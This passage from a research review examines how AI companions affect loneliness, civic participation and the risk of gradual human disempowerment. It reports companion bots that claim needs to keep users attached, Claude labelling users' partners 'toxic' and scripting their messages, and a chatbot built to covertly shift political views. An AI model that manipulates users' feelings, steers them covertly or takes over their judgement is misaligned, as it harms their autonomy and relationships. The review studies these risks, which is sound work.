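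Also, 63% of participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the second survey probably included too few contented heavy users. That would make heavy use look worse than it is. The researchers used a standard correction that estimates each person's chance of returning from their first-survey answers, but it can't fully account for reasons the survey didn't ask about.

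### Replika users before and after

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what people wrote on Reddit rather than what they remembered. They found 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts and comments from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum.

One comparison group came from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and another from general forums about films and cute animals. Yuan and colleagues gave the people in the general forums a made-up starting date. They then matched Replika users with similar people from the comparison groups and calculated:

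effect = change among Replika users − change among similar non-users

Suppose the share of posts mentioning loneliness rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% among the others. The estimated effect would be 1 percentage point. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, removes lasting differences between the groups and any trend they share.

Compared with similar people, Replika users came to express more emotion and grief and to focus more on relationships. But they also used more language associated with loneliness and suicidal thoughts.

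The method would be convincing if Replika users' lives would otherwise have changed in the same way as the comparison groups'. But people often look for a companion because something has recently gone wrong. One person wrote in the forum that they were losing friends, living on a fixed income and finding the loneliness hard to bear, and asked whether Replika could help. That person might have become lonelier even without a chatbot. Matching people on their earlier posts misses such trouble if they hadn't written about it.

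The date people started using Replika is also uncertain, since they may use it for months before posting about it. What they write also doesn't always reflect how they feel. Someone who has found a forum where others discuss loneliness may just become more willing to mention their own, which would be a real change but not necessarily a bad one.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 15 companion users, some of whom described relying on the chatbot too much or withdrawing from people. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says the effects depend heavily on context.

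### Are isolated people at greater risk?

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using chatbots. This share was about 3 percentage points higher for each standard deviation decrease in the size of a person's circle of close friends and relatives. Non-binary users were about 18 percentage points more likely than women to give this reason, perhaps because some have less support offline. Single people were slightly less likely to give it than people in relationships, so lacking a partner doesn't seem to be what draws people to companions.

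People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on a seven-point well-being scale than others who used them equally intensively. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots most or confided in them most. But this held only when Zhang and colleagues sorted people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, not by how they described their relationship with the chatbot.

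Isolated people were worse off overall, but Zhang and colleagues found good evidence that the well-being gap associated with companionship use was no wider for them than for others. In one analysis, having a social network one standard deviation smaller went with a well-being score 0.49 points lower, and using chatbots mainly for companionship went with a score 0.22 points lower. Someone in both situations would score about 0.7 points lower, the sum of the two gaps.

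*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported a stronger link among people with little human support. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) also claims more than the later results support. But those results don't support the hopeful view that companions make up for missing friends either. If they did, isolated people who used companions for company should have been closer in well-being to people with many friends, and they weren't.

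The picture changes for chatbot use in general. Heavier users reported higher well-being overall, and the size of this link depended on their network:

difference in well-being = 0.25 − 0.11 × network size

The difference is in points per standard deviation of heavier use, and network size is in standard deviations from the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that having many friends made less difference to the well-being of heavy users, which could mean that heavy use weakens the benefits of friendship. But by the same formula, heavy use went with a gain of 0.36 points for people with small networks and only 0.14 for people with large ones, which could equally mean that isolated people benefit most. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single survey.

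It is also odd that heavier use went with higher well-being here but with lower well-being in the year-long study, which came from many of the same researchers. How they measured intensity may partly explain this. One question was whether people felt proud to tell others they used chatbots, and happier people may be more likely to say yes.

Other surveys don't settle who is most at risk. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were better predictors. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users had higher well-being, especially if they were very lonely. We have good evidence that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots,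 but conflicting evidence about whether they are more likely to be harmed by it.

### What users say they gain

Many users describe benefits. One Reddit user said that over a year, a Replika named Angel had become an assistant, companion and close friend. Another preferred Replika as a partner because they could say anything to it, which felt like a weight being lifted. Yuan and colleagues' interviewees said their companions made them feel understood and gave them a safe place to express themselves. Some also rehearsed social situations with their companions and became more confident.

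Users are the best judges of whether a conversation comforted them, and comfort is worth something even if nothing else in their lives changes. They are less reliable judges of how many friends they would have had without the chatbot, including when they blame it for their withdrawal.

One of these benefits has experimental support. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study by Dunn and colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. They also rated it no worse than the others did, so a supportive rehearsal didn't seem to leave them disappointed with the real person. Dunn thinks the AI helped mainly with working out how to begin. This is good evidence that a chatbot can encourage people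 to talk to each other, at least when they already have someone to talk to and something specific to say.

### Younger adults and teenagers

Younger adults use chatbots for company the most, but far more of them try it than become attached. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a survey of Americans and Britons in which nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate.

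Older age can also be a risk factor. In the year-long Character.AI study, older users ended up using chatbots somewhat more for companionship than younger users who had started at a similar level. Participants were about 29 on average, so "older" here often means people in their thirties and forties.

The most widely quoted figures on teenagers come from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. The survey counted ChatGPT and Claude if teenagers used them as companions, but not if they used them only for homework.

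Most of these teenagers still preferred people. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that 80% of companion users spent more time with real friends than with chatbots, and 67% found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people. Education Week (2025) reports that about a third found time with AI more satisfying than time with friends, but according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), that third also includes teenagers who found the two equally satisfying.

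Only 6% of the teenage companion users in one survey spent more time with chatbots than with friends, according to BusinessGhana. They made up about 4% of all the teenagers surveyed, or roughly 46 people. The same share of all American teenagers would still be a large number. But the survey doesn't show whether these teenagers saw more of their friends before they started using chatbots, and some may have had few friends to begin with.

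About a third of teenage users had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. This pattern is more common and may matter more for functional substitution, but a question about time wouldn't detect it. Education Week reports that 12% felt comfortable telling a chatbot things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Some of them may otherwise have told nobody.

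Teenagers reported benefits too. According to BusinessGhana, 39% had tried out skills with an AI and then used them in real life. Education Week reports that 18% talked to companions for advice, 17% because companions are always available and 14% because they don't judge.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Among those who used AI every day, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The survey covered all kinds of AI, including search summaries and homework help, so it doesn't measure companion use specifically. Age may explain part of the gap, since teenagers use AI more often than younger children and may be lonelier. Common Sense Media, which supports banning AI companions for minors, acknowledges that lonely children may be turning to AI for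 support.

Lonelier children were also more likely to use AI in ways that could help them make friends. Among AI users who often or sometimes felt lonely, 46% had practised conversations or social skills with it, compared with 36% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. The lonelier group was also more likely to have discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI (45% compared with 31%). A quarter of the children who had discussed these things with AI said they sometimes felt that it understood them better than most people do.

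Practising with a chatbot could help a lonely 12-year-old make friends, or it could be a way to put that off. Common Sense Media plans to repeat the survey with new groups of children each time, so it will show how AI use changes from year to year but not what later happens to the children who practise.

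## Could AI companions reduce civic participation?

The studies of AI users measured loneliness, well-being and time with other people, but not whether anyone stopped voting, volunteering or going to meetings. The things that bring people into public life are mostly different from the things that keep friends together.

### Why people take part

In the standard account, by the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady, people stay out of politics "because they can't; because they don't want to; or because nobody asked" (quoted in Aggeborn, Lajevardi and Nyman, 2020, *Disentangling the Impact of Civil Association Membership on Political Participation*).

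Whether people can take part depends on time, money and civic skills, which *Beyond SES* (Brady, Verba and Schlozman, 1995) defines as the communication and organising skills that political activity requires. Adults develop many of these skills outside politics, at work, in organisations and in places of worship. In an essay for The American Prospect, the same researchers give the example of a school book fair. A parent who runs the fair learns how to organise an event and meets people who may later ask for help with a campaign.

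Verba, Burns and Schlozman (2003), in *Unequal at the Starting Line*, estimated how strongly skills and requests predict participation, using 1990 interviews with 2,517 Americans. On average, people had done 2.11 of eight political acts, such as voting, contacting an official, protesting or serving on a local board. The researchers scored skills by whether people had recently written a letter, helped make decisions at a meeting, planned or chaired a meeting, or given a speech at work, in church or in another organisation. They scored requests by whether anyone in those places had asked them to vote a certain way or take some other political action. After adjustment for education, income and other differences, people with the highest score for requests had done about two more acts than people with the lowest. The corresponding gap for skills was about one and a half acts.

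AI could affect both skills and requests. Assistants can now draft a letter, plan a meeting and write a speech, which are three of the four skills on the list. That helps people who would never have dared write to the council, but it gives less practice to those who would have learned by doing the work themselves. Requests are harder to replace, because a companion doesn't belong to the tenants' association and there is no reason for it to invite its user to the next meeting.

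### Why acquaintances matter more than close friends

Close friends tend to know each other and hear about the same things. An acquaintance from work or a choir knows other people and may belong to a group none of the friends has heard of. People also have far more acquaintances than close friends. Suppose a woman has 5 close friends and 100 acquaintances, and each friend is five times as likely as each acquaintance to ask her to join something. She would get 100 requests from acquaintances for every 25 from friends. Even if she were twice as likely to agree when a friend asked, two-thirds of the things she joined would come through acquaintances.

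These numbers are invented, and researchers disagree about how much more persuasive a friend is. Lim (2008), in *Social networks and political participation*, used the same American survey as Verba and colleagues and found little evidence that close ties recruit activists better than weak ones. How people knew each other mattered more. Ties formed in civic associations worked best for recruiting protesters, and ties between neighbours worked best for community activity. But *How strong are strong ties?* (2009), also using this survey, found that a close tie roughly doubled the chance that someone would accept an invitation to protest. If this is right, acquaintances could still account for most recruitment, because people have so many of them.

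Weak ties also help invitations to take part reach more people. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research in which people invited to a protest tended to invite others socially similar to the person who had invited them, so invitations between close friends soon stopped reaching anyone new. *Black Networks Matter* credits weak ties, and ties between different social groups, with helping the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests grow into a national movement.

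Civic participation could therefore fall even if close friendships last. If a man stops chatting to neighbours and colleagues but still has dinner with his two best friends every week, he may be no lonelier than before, yet he will hear about fewer meetings.

### Do groups make people active, or attract active people?

The survey evidence probably exaggerates how much participation depends on belonging to groups and being asked to take part, because people who care about politics are more likely to join groups, and organisers ask people who seem likely to say yes.

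Aggeborn and colleagues tested this for membership using Swedish surveys of the same people, repeated years later. When they compared different people, association members, even inactive ones, were 7.2 percentage points more likely than similar non-members to vote in European Parliament elections. When they followed the same people over time, the difference fell to 1.3 points, and the true difference could easily be zero. People still took part slightly more in other activities, such as contacting officials, signing petitions and demonstrating, when they were active members, but the link was about a quarter as strong as in the first comparison. On this evidence, a decline in membership would reduce participation, especially voting, much less than a simple comparison of members and non-members suggests. Bäck and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Sosiaalinen pääoma ja poliittinen osallistuminen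 Suomessa*, likewise found that Finns who were active in associations participated more in politics generally but were not significantly more likely to vote.

The evidence that personal requests increase participation is stronger. *Mobilizing on the margin* (Lim, 2010) matched people who had received a request with similar people who hadn't. Requests still seemed to increase participation, more so for activities outside elections than for campaign volunteering, but there was little sign that they increased donations. The effect was largest among the people least likely to be asked. Some of it may still reflect organisers asking people who were already likely to take part.

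If AI companions reduce civic participation by weakening social ties, people should first become less involved in community work and local campaigns. Voter turnout is more likely to change because of what people learn about politics, as seems to have happened with American television.

### From television and broadband to AI

Participation in organised activities fell more clearly than contact with friends when television channels reached Javanese villages and when broadband reached British homes. Expecting the same pattern with AI companions requires several assumptions.

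AI could reduce civic participation if it replaces some of the contact through which people hear about groups, and not just television and web searches. Zhao and colleagues' trial gives some evidence of this replacement, since people who gave up AI had more social interactions and a few turned to colleagues and relatives for help. But the researchers didn't record whether those conversations led to civic participation.

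Another assumption is that AI users have civic activity to lose. This is doubtful for many companion users, because isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and probably receive few requests to take part in civic activities. However, Lim's result suggests that the few requests they do get may matter more to them than to other people. Users of ordinary assistants are a much broader group, and many will have colleagues and neighbours who might ask them to join something.

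The effect also depends on how many people use AI:

people lost per 1,000 adults = 1,000 × share using AI × share taking part × fall among users

In the British broadband study, 28% of adults took part in some organisation. If AI reduced that share by a tenth among the 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, participation would fall by about 1 person per 1,000 adults. If it did so among the 49% who use chatbots at all, the fall would be about 14 per 1,000, close to the estimated loss from living nearer a British telephone exchange. The one-tenth reduction is a guess, and the figures come from two countries. But companions used by 4% of adults can't reduce national participation much unless nearly all their users drop out, while a modest effect among all chatbot users would be noticeable.

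### Hardly any direct evidence

None of the trials or panel studies of AI users described so far measured voting, volunteering or membership in organizations, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. The available figures measure only how often people use chatbots for political purposes.

Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* gives the closest evidence on this question. In May 2026, 11% of the people it classed as AI companion users had used a chatbot to explore whom or what to vote for. That group made up 27% of online adults, so about 3% of all online adults were companion users who had done this. Pew's February survey found that 13% of Americans used chatbots for news, according to The Next Web (2026). Neither figure shows whether these people would otherwise have asked a friend, read a newspaper or done neither.

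A trial could answer the question more directly. American states keep records of who voted, so researchers could pay randomly chosen people to give up AI in the months before an election and then check whether they voted. To have a good chance of detecting a 2-point change in turnout from around 50%, they would need roughly 10,000 people in each group, or fewer if they adjusted for past voting. Zhao and colleagues had 625 people in total. Counting requests to take part would be easier, because people receive them more often than they vote. Researchers could ask participants each week whether anyone had invited them to a meeting, asked them to volunteer or mentioned a local issue.

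### Talking politics with a chatbot

Chatbots can be very persuasive in political arguments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a British policy by text with an AI or human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and researched them in advance. The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. This advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly.

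This matters for civic life only if people have such conversations, and they rarely do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%.

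Their own experiment shows how much this limits persuasion. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. This shifted support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, though a broader measure of attitudes showed a small, statistically significant effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted support by 21 points. The quiet version raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations and never raised it with 40% of its users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page.

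The experiment studied persuasion, but it also bears on participation. If politics comes up so rarely, chatbots can't yet have replaced much of people's political conversation. For the same reason, they are poor substitutes for a colleague who mentions over lunch that the library may close. Someone who talks to colleagues less and to a chatbot more would miss remarks like this, much as early television viewers lost local political news.

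### When the chatbot does the asking

A chatbot could ask people to take part in civic life. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some talked for about seven minutes to an AI that encouraged them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform or animal welfare. Others talked to an AI about something neutral. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

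The AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, so it didn't work mainly by changing minds. Giving plenty of information about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective way to get signatures. Helping people plan how they would act worked better. This fits Verba, Schlozman and Brady's account, in which many people would take part but need a push.

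Signing a petition takes a minute, though, and the researchers paid people to have the conversation. Serving on a committee takes an evening a month for years, and people may keep going partly because the other members expect them. An AI that recruits someone doesn't provide that company unless it sends them to a group that does. *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact* (2025), a study of a city's public service chatbot, similarly argues that civic chatbots should show people the real networks around them instead of imitating warmth.

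AI could also make it easier to take part in civic life alone. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare parties' policies. Interviews with ten participants found that it made people curious and led them to reflect on their views without necessarily changing them. That is encouraging, but ten interviews can't show whether anyone became more likely to vote.

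Help with writing to officials could matter most for people with little education or money. Schlozman, Verba and Brady report that disadvantaged Americans sent less than a quarter as many political messages per person as advantaged ones. An assistant that turns a complaint about damp housing into a clear letter removes one obstacle. But better-off people can use it too. If officials receive thousands of fluent letters that took seconds to write, they may also stop treating a letter as a sign that the sender cares.

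The case for AI in deliberation, where people with opposing views try to reach a decision together, is more speculative. In the debating study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders. People will evidently listen to the other side from a chatbot. But the AI argued for one position, and nobody had to reach an agreement with a person who disagreed. A chatbot could prepare people for deliberation by explaining the other side fairly, or it could make them feel they had heard enough to skip it.

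### Does government suffer when fewer people turn up?

Lower attendance doesn't always make government worse. In Java, villages with more television channels had slightly lower turnout at meetings about their road projects but didn't lose more money to corruption. Engineers or auditors can catch a dishonest builder even when few villagers attend.

However, auditors can't tell a government what people need. Schlozman, Verba and Brady found that among Americans who contacted officials or took part in other ways, the disadvantaged were more than twice as likely as the advantaged to raise basic needs such as jobs, housing and health. They were also more likely to describe problems in their own families. But the advantaged were so much more active that officials received more messages from them supporting cuts to social programmes than from the disadvantaged supporting expansion.

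The harm from lower participation depends on who drops out. If AI companions mainly kept well-connected professionals at home, officials might hear from fewer people but get a more representative range of views. If they weakened churches and neighbourhood groups, poorer people would probably lose more, since churches are among the few places where Americans develop civic skills on fairly equal terms.

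## Could the loss of human ties lead to gradual human disempowerment?

Officials can ignore citizens who stop coming to meetings, but they still need those citizens to work, pay taxes and obey the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could remove this need, and that people would then lose influence over the institutions they live under. Companionship is one of the roles the paper predicts AI will take over. Whether losing human ties would help bring about that loss of influence is a separate question that researchers have studied much less.

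### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence the economy, culture and the state. People do so explicitly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and implicitly because these systems can't run without them. Companies sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gives them a reason to educate people and listen to them.

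The implicit influence may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. States that live on oil revenue come closest. They need less from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of a state funded mostly by taxes on AI profits. Even an oil state needs people to staff its police and army, but AI might eventually do that work too.

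Humans could gradually lose power without anyone planning it or any AI seeking power. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that leaves them to AI, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes people's jobs and the government pays them an income instead, they can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them.

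Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of what happens. They compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who have many thriving artists but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get land, energy or even food because AI-run businesses can outbid them, or they live under a state they can neither understand nor influence.

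### Where companions come in

According to the cultural part of the argument, ideas and customs compete to spread from person to person. A custom that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create culture and pass it on by themselves, a harmful idea could outlast the communities it damages.

Companions give people a reason to let AI into culture early. Few people can get unlimited affection and patience from others, and AI can supply both, so many will accept it even while it is worse company than a good friend. Kulveit and colleagues add that societies take time to learn to handle new risks, as they did with spam and addictive social media feeds. Staying away from AI also puts people at a disadvantage once other people's social lives depend on it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine companions working as colleagues, advisers, partners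 and therapists, and count this as relative disempowerment. They don't think it is obviously bad in itself, but it would leave people less able to steer their own culture.

Nowhere do they claim that people become powerless because they see less of their friends. AI could take most of the jobs in a country where everyone still had a full social life. It could also empty the clubs of a country that still needed every worker. The claim that lost ties contribute to disempowerment therefore needs a chain of its own:

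1. People rely on AI for company.
2. They rely less on each other.
3. They lose some of their capacity to organise.
4. They lose influence over culture and the state.
5. They can't reverse the change.

Any step could fail even if all the earlier ones hold. If each had a 70% chance of following from the ones before it, the chance of the whole chain would be:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The 17% is not an estimate of the risk of disempowerment, because the 70% is invented and people could lose power through unemployment alone. But the calculation shows that even good evidence for the first two steps would establish little about the last.

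### From company to organising

About one American adult in twenty uses a chatbot for company, so the first step has already happened for a minority. Some will find it hard to stop. In interviews reported in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users said their companions often claimed to have needs, which made the users feel responsible for them. One companion kept asking a woman to reassure him that she loved him. When another user worried that she would still be single at college, her companion told her she would meet many cool people, then added "and you have me".

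Some evidence supports the second step, but it is stronger for assistants than for companions because it comes mainly from the trial in which people gave up AI and saw others more often. The later steps have no direct evidence about AI.

Our only evidence for the third step comes from older media. Extra television channels in Java were linked to fewer neighbourhood associations, and faster broadband in Britain reduced involvement in parties and voluntary groups. AI could have a similar effect, but *Living with AI Companions* describes wider harm to social participation only as a possibility.

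*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests a way this could happen with companions in particular. Shared grief or anger after a disaster can push people to act together. If each person takes those feelings to a private chatbot, less of that pressure may build up. This would be functional substitution in politics. The idea is still conjecture, but researchers could test it by checking whether, after a flood or a factory closure, people who confide in chatbots go to fewer public meetings than similar neighbours who don't.

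Even with fewer groups, people may still be able to organise, since they can found new ones when they have a reason to. Village organisations in Indonesia became more common during the years when private television spread.

### From organising to power

There is little evidence for the fourth step as it applies to the state. Lower attendance at village meetings in Java didn't lead to more theft from road projects. Commercial television in Italy did shift votes towards the businessman who owned the channels. Ordinary citizens may have lost some influence there, but they lost it to another person.

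The argument about culture is more specific to companions. Knox and colleagues reason that as AI companions make up more of someone's relationships, other people influence that person less and AI influences them more. This could also affect people without companions, through friends who have them. If most companions express similar views, they could make their users more alike. If they reinforce whatever each user says, they could lead users towards beliefs that nobody around them shares. Knox and colleagues doubt that these two effects would cancel out.

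The second effect seems worse for organising, because people who no longer share an understanding of the world will struggle to agree on what to demand. But nobody has measured either effect across a society. When a chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against people's views on an economic policy, those views barely changed, so everyday conversation with AI doesn't yet seem to influence politics strongly.

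The fifth step requires a loss that people can't undo. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it permanently. A society could have little influence now and still be likely to recover it. On this account, dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment.

Individuals seem able to reverse course fairly quickly, judging by the changes Zhao and colleagues saw within two weeks. Groups are harder to restore. Someone who gives up a chatbot can phone a friend the same day, but can't go back to a choir that has folded. But none of the studies of television or the internet found a permanent loss. Most of the harm among the Pittsburgh families faded within about three years, and the Italian effect on voting lasted for five elections. Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could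 be permanent mainly because AI would do the work and run the security forces, and the loss of human ties adds little to that argument.

The history of older media supports a more modest claim, that civic life can shrink through choices that make sense to each person. Javanese villagers who stayed in to watch television weren't trying to close their savings clubs. This is a small version of the unplanned drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though most village groups survived.

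### Does AI break the comparison?

Television may be a poor guide to how far the loss could go, because people made the programmes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread but still needed people to create it and pass it on. AI could eventually replace human thinking at every stage. A villager who skipped a meeting to watch a soap opera still heard words written by a person, unlike someone who skips it to talk to an AI companion.

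Because of this difference, the record of older media can't put an upper limit on the harm, but the difference doesn't show that the harm will be greater. The best early example in *Gradual Disempowerment* is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

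Sydney shows that a cultural pattern can survive partly because AI reproduces it easily. But people still chose whether to pass it on or stop it. They spread it because they found it fascinating, and companies now adjust their chatbots to suppress it.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global, but Jedlička doubts this because countries differ in their laws and institutions. He also suggests that fear of advanced AI could set off a "social singularity",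 a social upheaval that redirects the technology before it arrives.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let R be the share of some social role that AI has taken over, g the speed at which reliance spreads, and b the strength of the backlash:

yearly change in R = gR − bR²

Reliance stops growing when R reaches g ÷ b. If g is 0.1, AI ends up taking over half the role when b is 0.2 and all of it when b is 0.1.

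Jedlička objects, roughly, that gradual scenarios set b to zero. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect it to weaken as AI spreads. Companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, and governments could use AI to detect protests before they grow. The disagreement is therefore about whether b rises or falls as R grows, and we have no data on that.

Jedlička expects companions to produce both loyalty and backlash. He describes an experiment in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak, and took comfort from them when separated from their mothers. Other people may feel that an AI is restricting their freedom and turn against it. He acknowledges that no conclusive evidence shows AI replacing people in relationships over the long term. He also accepts that a gradual decline could last a long time before sudden unrest interrupted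 it. That would be a serious problem if many of the associations that might have led the resistance had already closed because of the decline.

His examples of resistance are also a poor fit for companions. A weaver knew that a machine threatened his wages, yet Jedlička notes that even machine-breaking often had only a short-lived impact. When a savings club folds because its members would rather stay at home, there is no obvious opponent to resist. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice in the same way. Because culture shapes what people want, they may experience the change as a new preference and never feel that they have lost anything.

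The loss of human ties could plausibly lead to gradual human disempowerment, but this is hard to test because a lack of complaints would count as evidence for it. Most of the American adults whom Rainie and Anderson surveyed did expect AI to weaken human bonds.

### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that everyone would lose power. He argues that even if AI did all the work, people would own the companies and collect the profits, so they would still decide through their spending which films, ideas and companions succeed. People whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing. Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and heads of AI companies could lose control of AI that did what they wanted.

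He therefore thinks power is more likely to end up with a small group. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't share human goals. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with AI's help, and that handing decisions to trustworthy AI might be good for people.

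Jan Kulveit commented on the post that buyers' preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture helps decide what people want to buy. He also argued that formal owners can lose control of what they own. For example, British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that kings had lost their power through rebellions and executions rather than gradually. Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the scenario and found it more convincing than he had expected, though still not very likely.

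His point about copying people who flourish is weaker for lost ties than for addiction. Others are warned when they see a man lose his job because he talks to a chatbot all night. They would see nothing wrong with someone who is content at home but no longer hears about the tenants' meeting, and much of the harm falls on his neighbours.

Davidson's view that power would become concentrated fits the civic evidence better than the idea that everyone would lose it. If fewer people organise, influence is likely to pass to those who still do, or to whoever controls the medium that keeps everyone else at home. That could greatly harm most people without disempowering humanity as a whole.

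### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study counts a conversation as disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Taking advice or losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, doesn't count by itself. The researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for these harms.

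Severe cases were rare. In its summary of the research, Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for disempowerment, the highest rate of any topic, compared with less than 1% for software development.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote romantic messages word for word, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Some people sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users had let Claude do much of the judging and talking that their relationships depended on, even though they hadn't replaced the people in their lives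 with it.

Users had usually asked for this, and Claude rarely pushed them towards a decision they hadn't invited it to make. They gave conversations with disempowering potential a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. But users who had come to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, still rated the conversations well.

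This is some of the only evidence on whether people would notice losing control. It suggests that they notice when a message to a girlfriend goes wrong, but may not notice when their view of her becomes less accurate. But people who rate conversations may not be typical, and because each rating covers a whole conversation, users may have liked something else about it.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or better models may have made fewer basic errors for users to complain about, so these conversations became a larger share of the sample. The grading was also fairly rough. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and more than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's,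 which is a loose test on a four-level scale.

About a quarter of conversations showing moderate or severe reliance on Claude came from people whose human support had collapsed. Most of the others came from people who had some support but felt it had gaps. Claude may have filled those gaps or helped create them.

Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without these personal harms. Someone could see the world accurately and live by their own values in a society that no longer needed them. The researchers suggest the two could be linked if people who defer to AI outcompete people who don't at work. Important decisions could then start to reflect the AI's values long before AI makes those decisions alone. The researchers had no data on this or on users' friendships. They examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether people who let Claude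 judge their partners or script their family quarrels ended up with fewer people to turn to.

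## Can design or law keep companions from replacing people?

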